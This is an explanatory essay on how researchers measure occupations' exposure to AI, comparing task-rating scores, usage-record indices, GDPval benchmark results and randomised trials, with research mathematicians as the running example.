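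Small changes can alter the top of the ranking, even among GPT-4's own labels. Blockchain engineers, court reporters and proofreaders each missed a perfect score by only half a mark on a single task. In a comparison of 750 occupations, the highest score GPT-4 gave with its reworded rubric was 0.98, so mathematicians no longer had a perfect score. The current task list on O*NET OnLine includes mentoring others on mathematical techniques, which is not among the 11 rated tasks. If a rater labeled that task E0 because it needs personal contact, the score would fall to 11/12, or 0.917, and mathematicians would drop from first place to ninth.

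### The score for professors

Most research mathematicians are not in this occupation, because O*NET classes them as university mathematics teachers. Frank and colleagues give that occupation a score of 0.542. The two occupations' scores differ because a professor's tasks include giving lectures, holding office hours, grading exams and keeping attendance records.

The same list gives scores for the other expert occupations that matter here:

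| Occupation | Number of tasks | Score (GPT-4's β) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 11 | 1.000 |
| Computer programmers | 17 | 0.941 |
| Statisticians | 19 | 0.789 |
| Physicists | 15 | 0.700 |
| University mathematics teachers | 24 | 0.542 |
| Economists | 13 | 0.500 |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 13 | 0.500 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 26 | 0.462 |
| University physics teachers | 24 | 0.417 |

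Physicists and university physics teachers differ in the same way as the two groups of mathematicians. The average for the two mathematical occupations, weighted by their number of jobs in May 2025, is 0.56, which is in the middle of this table.

The professors' score is a poor guide to how AI affects their research, though, because all 24 tasks count equally and only one of them is conducting research and publishing the findings. If AI went from being useless at research to doing all of it, that task's label would change from E0 to E1, and the score would rise by 1/24, or about 0.04. A professor who spends 30% of her time on research would notice a much bigger change in her work. A lecturer at a community college, who may do no research, has the same score.

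So neither the 1.000 nor the 0.542 describes the people who are most affected by AI's progress in mathematics.

### What a perfect score leaves open

E1 covers tasks that take half as long with AI, tasks that no longer need a person, and everything in between. In the simple model of hours and prices, a score of 1.000 therefore means only that s, the share of the work that AI does, is at least 0.5. If demand is elastic enough, expert hours rise when s is 0.5 or 0.9 but fall to zero when s is 1, and all three values are consistent with a score of 1.000.

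The expertise model's predictions depend on whether AI takes over the hard tasks or the easy ones. An average score doesn't distinguish these cases, because computing with data gets the same score as discovering new mathematics.

The labels are also out of date, and few people would now give the same ones. Using human labels, Eloundou and colleagues found lower exposure in occupations where science and critical thinking matter more. Occupations where mathematics matters more had slightly lower exposure to a chat window alone, but much higher exposure once the raters allowed for extra software. GPT-4 rated mathematical research E1, which was too generous in 2023. That rating looks about right after the proofs of 2026, but only because the models have changed. The human labels were more accurate than GPT-4's in 2023 but are less accurate now.

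Finally, exposure scores measure effects on time, not who would pay for the work. Proofreaders and mathematicians have almost the same score. A publisher pays a proofreader for a text without mistakes, and has no reason to keep paying once software delivers one. But a university may still want a mathematician who can teach and explain, even if a machine has proved the theorem. Demand for mathematics professors depends mostly on enrolment and state budgets, which task ratings don't measure.

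### Older measures based on abilities and patents

Two measures from before ChatGPT don't rely on anyone's estimate of how much time AI would save. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the first version of one of them in 2018. It uses O*NET's records of the abilities each occupation requires, such as mathematical reasoning or oral expression. They link the capabilities of AI systems to those abilities, then add up each occupation's exposure across the abilities it needs.

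University mathematics teachers rank at the 90th percentile on this measure but only at the 63rd on one of Eloundou and colleagues' scores, according to Singulariki. One likely reason is that a professor needs mathematical reasoning as much in a lecture hall as at her desk, so the ability looks exposed in both places, even though lecturing still needs a person in the room. A measure based on abilities also cannot separate her research from her grading.

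Michael Webb (2020) compares the wording of job tasks with the wording of patents, and gives each occupation separate scores for software, robots and AI. The scores depend less on anyone's opinion, but they cover only what inventors have chosen to patent. That is a serious gap for mathematics, because nobody in the United States can patent a theorem, and a company can build a general-purpose model that proves theorems without filing a patent that mentions proofs.

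Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with eight older measures, which together with pay explained roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the scores. With the other measures held constant, an occupation at the top of Webb's AI scale had a β only about 0.08 higher than one at the bottom, and the score based on abilities made almost no difference. Because several of the eight measures overlap, these small differences don't mean the older rankings are unrelated to the new one. But a study that uses only one of the older measures could easily reach a different list of exposed occupations.

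### Evidence instead of a model's opinion

GPT-4 gave its labels without looking anything up. This is the main objection of Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*. They argue that policymakers shouldn't rely on scores that come only from what a model absorbed in training. In one test, they had models label tasks this way and changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels.

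GPT-4 was not tested, but at that rate about two of the 11 labels behind the mathematicians' score would differ from one run to another. Because all 11 were already at the maximum, any change would lower the score. Occupations at the top of a noisy ranking usually owe their position partly to chance.

Mouchel and colleagues instead use a program to search about 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and about 19,000 research abstracts for evidence relevant to each of the 18,796 combinations of occupation and task in a newer version of O*NET. A model then chooses a label based on this evidence and survey data about the occupation, such as how much it depends on face-to-face contact. The rubric is also newer and assumes an AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. They ran this method with three open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

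Models given evidence changed fewer than 1.6% of their labels when the temperature changed. To test whether evidence also improved the labels, Mouchel and colleagues showed five people the old and new labels for 200 cases where evidence had changed the label, in random order and without reasons. The majority preferred the label based on evidence in 70.1% of cases and the other one in 24.3%. The new scores also correlated 3.5% to 9.2% more strongly with a measure of what people use Claude for.

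The stability result is convincing but modest, because a model given the same articles each time could be consistently wrong. The human test is weaker than it looks because all five judges were authors or members of their research group, and they agreed only moderately (0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The closer match with recorded use is partly to be expected from the method, since newspapers tend to write about AI where people already use it.

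Mathematics shows the weakness of relying on such evidence. The research abstracts cover AI, work and the economy, so papers about new theorems would mostly be missing. The news stops in early 2026, before the results that changed most people's minds. A score based on reports of what AI has done will lag for any occupation that AI has only just begun to affect. Mouchel and colleagues say researchers should redo the scores regularly, which would help if the new evidence included work from the occupation's own field.

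They also weight each task by the share of their work that people in the occupation say it takes up, instead of counting all tasks equally. That would be a real improvement for professors, but it would still average together those who do research and those who only teach, because O*NET puts them in the same occupation.

### Counting the steps

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, raise a different objection, that a rubric produces a label but no record of how the rater chose it. They have a language model act as a worker, break a task into steps, and estimate how long each step takes and how much of that time AI could save. They do this three times for each task and take the middle result.

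One example is a restaurant host who takes reservations. An earlier study's rubric, updated for newer models, produced an estimate that AI would save 80% to 100% of the time. Counting the steps produced an estimate of 0% to 25%. One step is keeping the waiting list up to date and calling people when a table becomes free. A chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's systems can do little more than draft a message, which is not the slow part.

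Wan and colleagues call a task exposed if AI saves at least a quarter of the time, a lower threshold than Eloundou and colleagues use. By counting steps, they found that 46.6% of 857 occupations have at least half of their tasks exposed, compared with 68.7% under the updated rubric. Because they keep the reasoning, they can also identify obstacles to using AI, which include physical work, live interaction, privacy rules and company systems that a chatbot can't access.

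The method would suit mathematical research, where a single label hides which tasks AI speeds up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a research project takes 100 hours: 10 to choose the question, 15 to read, 50 to look for a proof, 15 to check it and 10 to write it up. An AI agent that returns a machine-checked proof might cut these to 10, 5, 5, 3 and 5. The total would fall to 28 hours, a saving of 72%, and choosing the question would grow from a tenth of the project to more than a third. The rubric would also give an E1 if AI helped only with the search for a proof and saved all 50 hours. The difference matters to a department deciding whom to hire, because only the first case removes most of the need for people who are good at checking.

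But a lower score is not necessarily more accurate. A language model simulates the worker, so the hours are generated by a model, just as GPT-4's labels were, although readers can now see where a mistake might be. Nobody timed a real host or mathematician. Wan and colleagues also limit their estimates to chatbots, while the newer rubric of Mouchel and colleagues assumes an agent that can use a browser and log in to websites. Some of the obstacles that Wan and colleagues list, such as access to company systems, may therefore matter less for agents.

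## Measuring exposure from recorded AI use

All the scores so far rest on guesses about how much time AI would save an imagined worker. AI companies keep records of what people ask their models to do, and economists can score occupations by how often each kind of work appears in these records. This gives a different ranking. Mathematicians come first on GPT-4's task ratings but are not in the top ten on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. Market research analysts, who tie with economists on the task ratings, come fifth on Anthropic's measure.

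### How a conversation becomes part of a score

The best-known series is the Anthropic Economic Index. Its first edition covered more than four million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, according to Techzine. Later editions used seven-day samples, but for the latest, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day.

A language model labels each transcript, and the economists analyze the totals. The model first classifies the conversation as work, coursework or personal. About 35% of chats are personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends. The classification matters for mathematics because Anthropic found that mathematical queries are characteristic of coursework, and counting homework as research would badly overstate how much mathematicians use AI.

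The model then picks the O*NET task that best fits the conversation. It has to rely on the conversation's content because Anthropic doesn't know the user's job. If a baker asks Claude to explain a clause in her lease, the conversation may well count towards lawyers' measured exposure.

The last label describes how much the user left to Claude. Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input ("translate this document") or only sends the result back for changes. It calls a conversation augmented if the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or asks for comments. Augmented use made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Automated use is more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface (the API). Anthropic classed 77% of their use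 as automated in September 2025.

These labels describe how people write their requests, so they are a rough guide to whether AI replaces anyone. A mathematician who types "prove this lemma" and then spends a week checking the answer counts as automated use. Ernest Ryu's 12 hours of correcting ChatGPT would count as augmented use, even though the model did work that a collaborator might otherwise have done. The labels also depend on the classification method. PPC Land reports that the automated share of API use fell sharply over the winter of 2025–26, and attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified.

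### Anthropic's observed exposure score

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic turned such records into a score for each occupation. They count a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings give it some exposure and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half. They then average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time it takes up. In simplified form:

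observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × mark), where the mark is 1 for automated use, 0.5 for augmented use and 0 for little or no use

Take the professor who spends half her time teaching, 30% on research and 20% on administration. Suppose the records show augmented use for research, automated use for half of the administration, and nothing else. Her occupation's score is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. If people began to hand over whole research problems, the mark for research would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the score to 0.40. The same change would barely affect the task ratings, which count every task equally.

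Weighting by time is an improvement, but Mouchel and colleagues point out that the time shares come from a language model. The measure also carries over errors from the 2023 ratings, because a task that the raters thought was beyond AI scores zero no matter how often people now use Claude for it.

The raters had thought a language model could speed up 97% of the tasks that appeared in the first four editions of the index. Many other tasks that AI could speed up barely appear in the records. For example, the raters marked authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. They suggest that laws, missing software and the need for a person to check the result slow adoption. Across computer and mathematical occupations, the average theoretical score is 94% and the observed score is 33%.

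### Microsoft's Copilot study

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) analyzes 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, between January and September 2024. It classifies each conversation both by what the user was trying to do and by what the AI did. For example, if someone asks how to print a document, the user is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is training someone to use it.

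Classifying the user's activities separately from the AI's distinguishes help from replacement in a way that Anthropic's labels don't. When a student asks why a proof works, for example, the student is learning mathematics and the AI is doing part of a professor's job. The two sets of activities did not overlap in 40% of the conversations.

Microsoft's score for an occupation combines how many of its activities appear in the conversations, how often the AI completed them, and how much of each activity it could handle. In the version published in July 2025, interpreters and translators ranked first, historians second and customer service representatives sixth.

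The study matched conversations to broad activities that many occupations share, whereas Anthropic matched them to specific tasks. With broad activities, even a tiny occupation gets a score, because conversations about similar activities count toward it, whoever had them. The United States has only a few thousand historians, who could hardly have generated enough chats to reach second place on their own.

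*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this is a general problem. It compares chat records with a national survey of workers about their jobs and AI use, and finds that measures based on chat records tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations.

### The rankings compared

The three most exposed occupations in Anthropic's top ten are computer programmers (74.5%), customer service representatives (70.1%) and data entry keyers (67.1%), according to The Decoder. The next four are medical record specialists (67%), market research analysts (65%), sales representatives (63%) and financial analysts (57%), according to AI Productivity, which reports that the data came from August to November 2025. The table compares these results with GPT-4's ratings and Microsoft's list of the 40 occupations with the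 highest scores.

| Occupation | GPT-4's task rating (β) | Anthropic's observed exposure | Microsoft's top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 1.000 | not in top ten | 17th |
| Computer programmers | 0.941 | 75% (1st) | not listed |
| Physicists | 0.700 | not in top ten | not listed |
| University mathematics teachers | 0.542 | not in top ten | not listed |
| Economists | 0.500 | not in top ten | not listed |
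| Market research analysts | 0.500 | 65% (5th) | 37th |
| Financial analysts | 0.462 | 57% (7th) | not listed |

Lawyers are on neither list. The first column contains ratings for an imagined worker in 2023, and each of the other two depends on how one company's customers used its AI. Programmers are missing from Microsoft's list, probably because few of them used a search engine's chatbot for serious coding in 2024. By contrast, Claude has many customers who write software.

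Market research analysts have an observed exposure of 65% but a β of only 50% because the two scores use different scales. A task that needs extra software counts as half in β, but it can count fully in observed exposure if people have automated it. If all 13 of the analysts' tasks were of this type, β would be 50% and observed exposure could reach 100%.

Economists have the same β and number of tasks, but their observed score must be below 57%, or they would have taken the financial analysts' place on the list. Part of the difference may come from who uses AI for these tasks. Anthropic found that 80% of the conversations that produce marketing content are for work, and some of those surely come from small-business owners. Few people outside the profession need an economic forecast. Market research would then score highly partly because people who never employed an analyst can now do some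 of it themselves. That use doesn't take work away from anyone.

Legal work has a similar complication, because a client who gets an answer from Claude instead of calling a lawyer may reduce demand for lawyers even if no lawyer uses AI. Stanford researchers who studied Claude conversations found that people were especially likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, mostly on legal and financial questions, according to a report carried by Webull. Massenkoff and McCrory list representing clients in court among the tasks AI can't yet do, so the exposed part of the profession is mostly office work.

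### Who the records miss

Mathematicians are hard to find in these records because there are few of them. They hold 2,030 of the roughly 155 million jobs in the United States. If all American workers used Claude equally often, a million work conversations would include about 13 from mathematicians, or roughly one for each of their 11 rated tasks. Even if mathematicians used it ten times as much as everyone else, each task would get only about 12 conversations. Students and engineers with mathematical questions at work would easily outnumber them.

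Surveys don't solve this, because a random sample of 10,000 American workers would include a mathematician only about one time in eight. Anthropic's average exposure of 33% for computer and mathematical occupations doesn't help either, because it is weighted by employment and most of the group's more than five million workers are in computing.

Records of use also measure how often people do something, and the most important uses in mathematics have been rare, so an index of recorded use could stay flat during the year in which AI overtook the profession. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts took very few prompts compared with the millions of conversations in a usage study, and those prompts would not have appeared in any public index because the model was unreleased. Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with one mathematician at Anthropic.

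Each company's data also covers only some of its own users. Computer and mathematical work makes up about 30% of Claude use but 4% of American jobs. Google's *AI & Economy ATLAS* has a wider reach, with about 15 million conversations from more than 150 countries (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI*). It leaves out Google's products for businesses because the company keeps no logs of them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Automation would be most likely in businesses, so ATLAS could well understate it.

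Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI. An occupation's score therefore averages over people who have changed how they work and people who haven't.

Outside researchers have had little chance to check any of this because a handful of companies hold the data. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that let three outside institutions conduct their own studies of Claude use through its privacy-protecting software. The Stanford study came from that pilot.

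### Scientists and research mathematicians

Studies of researchers show more about mathematics than occupation scores do. In *AI for Scientific Discovery*, Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues (2026) classified 207,049 research sessions on Claude's personal plans from August and September 2026. They used a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields instead of O*NET. Mathematics, statistics and computer science made up a larger share of the sessions than of the world's researchers, while chemistry and medicine made up a smaller share.

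Researchers used Claude mostly for analysing data and writing. Writing took up 16% of research time but accounted for 32% of sessions in the chat and office versions of Claude. Generating ideas and gathering data were the most important tasks according to a survey of 528 researchers, but researchers used Claude much less for those.

Hermle and colleagues also tested their classifier, which few studies of this kind do. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels, which are probably tidier than real conversations, it identified the field 83% of the time and the exact task 69% of the time. Findings about whole fields are therefore more reliable than findings about tasks, and scores that add up individual tasks for a small occupation are the least reliable.

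A study of public code gives the opposite impression of mathematics. As of February 2026, about 1.4% of mathematicians with a profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compared with up to 3.4% of economists and social scientists, according to a summary of *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* Mathematics tied with environmental science for the lowest share. Both findings can be true, since most mathematicians don't write much code and can discuss a proof in a chat window without using GitHub. Hermle and colleagues also assigned sessions to fields by topic, so an engineer's research question about an equation may count as mathematics, and a few heavy users can generate many sessions.

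OpenAI's economists avoided part of this problem because they knew who their users were. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, including mathematicians, on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

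Usage records end when the conversation does, so it isn't clear what happened after the other two-thirds. The scientist may have accepted the answer, checked it by hand or given up. Heavy use alone therefore doesn't show whether AI is a substitute or a complement. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google survey of more than 600 people in which scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI's output. These answers suggest that AI is a complement, at least for scientists who already have jobs, but they don't show whether laboratories that save this time will hire more scientists.

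### Which occupations are exposed first

How occupations rank by exposure depends on whether exposure means that AI could do the work, that people use AI for it, or that AI does it on its own.

Mathematicians have a strong claim to be the most exposed occupation when exposure is measured by what AI could do. GPT-4's ratings put them first in 2023 for poor reasons, but the machine-checked proofs of 2026 are far better evidence than any rating. The claim applies to proving theorems, but not to the lectures and office hours that take up much of a professor's week.

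Among occupations that need long training, computer programmers rank first in recorded AI use by a clear margin, followed by market research analysts and financial analysts. Economists and scientists are some distance behind in the published rankings, though scientists still use AI more than most occupations do. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientific occupations were over-represented in Gemini use relative to their share of employment. Lawyers probably rank below the analysts, but the data don't show exactly where. The share of jobs with recorded AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks rose from 36% to 49% in the year to January 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

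Work that AI does unaided is much rarer. InternetUA reports that fewer than 10% of the interactions in ATLAS seemed to aim at automating non-routine thinking, and that the average worker used Gemini for only 21% of their tasks. The Stanford researchers found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of Claude conversations. Unaided AI work is most common in customer service and data entry, because companies have built AI into software that runs without a person in each exchange.

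Among highly trained workers, programmers are again the most affected. People hand over more to Claude Code than to the chat version, even for the same kind of output. The difference is clearest for blog posts in Anthropic's June 2026 figures. The median chat that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. Occupations that now use AI mainly through chat could therefore move up the list quickly once they switch to agents.

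By late 2026, AI could also find some proofs from a single prompt. Research mathematics therefore reached the unaided stage before most expert work did, even though it hardly appeared in the usage rankings. The mathematicians most exposed are those paid only to prove theorems, mostly doctoral students and postdocs.

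## Tests and experiments on expert work

Researchers have to set up comparisons to find out whether work done with AI is any good and how long it would have taken without AI, because records of AI use don't contain this information. Some ask professionals to compare AI's work with a colleague's without knowing which is which, and others randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Blind comparisons now favour AI on most well-defined office work. Randomised trials have given less consistent results and have become harder to run because many people now refuse to work without AI.

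### GDPval's blind comparisons

The best-known blind comparison is *GDPval*, a set of professional tasks published by OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, whose workers earn a total of $3 trillion a year, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). These are the occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, excluding those done mostly away from a computer.

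GDPval's selection rule favours large occupations, so it covers lawyers, software developers and financial analysts, but not mathematicians, economists or physicists. Mathematicians in the official count earn about $260 million a year in total, compared with about $68 billion for the average GDPval occupation.

The task writers had at least four years of experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. Each took a request from their own work, attached the files a colleague would need, and supplied a finished product. One accounting task is to draw up a profit and loss statement for a band's autumn tour. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

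Other professionals in the same occupation then read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour. The published results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Every model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 judgements per model.

The best model in the 2025 paper was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, which is a little short of parity. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55% if a tenth of comparisons were ties.

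The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The test was also not perfectly blind, because the models' writing habits could reveal which one wrote an answer. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

A bigger limitation is that each request came with all the information needed to carry it out. Real clients often don't know what they want, and finding out is part of the expert's job. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend on talking to people or using a company's own software, and they found that models did worse when requests gave less context. In mathematics, working out what a client wants corresponds roughly to choosing the question.

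Even a model that often loses can save time. Suppose a professional lets the model try a seven-hour task once, spends an hour checking the result, and starts from scratch if it isn't good enough. If the model succeeds with probability w, the expected time is 1 + 7(1 − w) hours. With w at 0.476 this comes to 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. (GDPval's scores are only a rough guide to w, since a losing answer may still be usable and a winning one may still contain a mistake.)

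### Scores since the 2025 paper

By April 2026 the models were well past parity with professionals. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, so differences of two or three points probably don't mean much. With w at 0.849, the seven-hour task takes about two hours, half of which the professional spends checking.

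These are the most recent scores I would compare with professionals directly, because later ones mostly compare models with each other.

 In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of its next model, the company used GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, based on blind comparisons between models' work. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. By the usual chess formula, a lead of 254 points means winning about 81% of the time:

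chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−254/400)) ≈ 0.81

A model that professionals already found hard to match lost to its successor four times out of five. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points. This version sets one of DeepSeek's models at 1,600 points and rates the others relative to it, so its ratings can't be converted into a win rate against people.

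Using AI models as graders makes GDPval much cheaper to run, but the graders still disagree. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the human experts did.

AI models still score far below the maximum on harder tests. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose specialised tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12% when they released the test in November. They think it is a mistake to pick tasks by share of GDP, because they expect AI revenue to come from a few fields where better models are worth a high price. Focusing on those fields may be a good way to forecast AI companies' sales, but it is less useful for forecasting employment, since most people work in other fields.

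A better score also doesn't guarantee more use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines how businesses took up the company's newest models. Across 19 types of department, those where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of such models faster, with a correlation of 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation. With only 19 types of department, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7.

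### Developers who were slower with AI

In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They had spent an average of five years on the mature open-source projects used in the trial, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

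The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, such as Google's survey of scientists.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

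| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a time saving, but both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some programmers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some programmers from taking part.

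For example, suppose AI saves 60% of the time on a third of tasks and nothing on the rest, and that all tasks take equally long by hand. The average saving is 20%. If programmers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only 12%. Programmers will want to hold back more tasks as AI improves.

It was also hard to measure how long each task took, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

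METR's latest attempt, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In this November pilot, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used only one task, which suits AI well because a program's running time is easy to measure. It also can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

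### Lawyers and product developers

Trials in other professions have mostly found larger gains than METR's. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter, with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analyses, but their work contained some invented material. Because the trial included only students, it can't show how much experienced lawyers would gain.

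*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on work closer to research. In it, 776 Procter & Gamble employees spent a day on real product development problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced solutions as good as those of pairs without it. People who rarely did product development improved a lot with AI and did about as well as teams that included more experienced colleagues.

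A widely cited 2024 paper on materials scientists no longer counts as evidence, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data. The paper had reported that AI helped the best scientists most.

### Novices or experts

The belief that AI helps novices most comes from studies of earlier models. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained far more, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. In a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved the work of the weaker half by 43% and the stronger half by 17%.

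Part of that gap may come from how researchers measured quality. On a ten-point scale, a consultant who scores 4 without help can improve by 43%, but one who scores 7.5 can't, because that would take her to 10.7. The same gain in points is also a larger percentage for someone who starts with a lower score.

METR's 2025 trial at first seemed to fit the earlier pattern of AI helping novices more than experts, since very experienced programmers working on familiar code did not benefit from it. Later results from the returning programmers suggest that this was due more to the models of early 2025 than to the programmers, although the wide confidence interval leaves room for doubt. The METR trials also can't show whether novices gain more than experts, because they included no novices.

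Research on agents gives some reason to expect experts to gain more. Suproteem Sarkar's 2025 study of Cursor found that more experienced programmers accepted the agent's code more often, perhaps because they gave it clearer instructions. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, and programmers who accept more code don't necessarily get more done.

Novices may also learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They then scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others.

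The old belief that novices gain more from AI than experts has held up for a fairly narrow set of short, well-defined tasks, where the AI can supply knowledge that the novice lacks but little that the expert lacks. For longer work with agents, this section has no randomised trial that properly compares the two groups. Even where novices gain more, they may not be better off. If a beginner with AI does nearly as well as an expert, employers may hire more beginners, or they may decide they need fewer people of either kind.

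### From output per hour to jobs

These gains alone don't determine what happens to employment, which depends partly on the price elasticity of demand. The trials can't measure that elasticity because they give people a fixed set of tasks. If one person with AI matches two without, as in the Procter & Gamble trial, the company could do the same work with half the staff, or keep everyone and develop twice as many products.

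Output per person may also rise much less than the trials suggest, because each worker depends on others. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) tracked 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry over to the companies' software output or employment. With AI agents, code review was the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more of the code needed changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that developers with AI write much more code, but their releases of new software don't increase as much.

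A backlog of work awaiting human review protects jobs for a while. Mathematics may have less of this protection than software, because the proof checker Lean can check a proof as soon as it arrives.

Data on output alone can't separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. Epoch AI estimated how much work went into each day's contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, whose code is public. The share of contributors' working days that produced at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI warns that this isn't causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without AI.

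### What an experiment on demand would vary

An experiment on jobs would have to randomise employers instead of tasks and track their hiring over several years, but even that could mislead. Suppose two firms have ten analysts each, and one gets an AI that doubles each analyst's output. It wins customers from its rival and grows to 12 analysts, while the rival shrinks to four. AI would appear to create jobs, because the firm with it has three times as many analysts as the other, although the total has fallen from 20 to 16. To avoid this, researchers would have to randomise whole markets, such as cities or countries, which is hard to do with a product that anyone can buy online.

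A cheaper option is to vary the price buyers pay. A consultancy could offer a statistical analysis to 1,000 small firms, half of them at the usual price and the rest at 40% of it. Comparing the number of analyses each group bought would give an estimate of the elasticity. The experiment would have to last long enough for firms to find new uses for cheap analysis, and a one-off discount might just bring forward purchases they had already planned.

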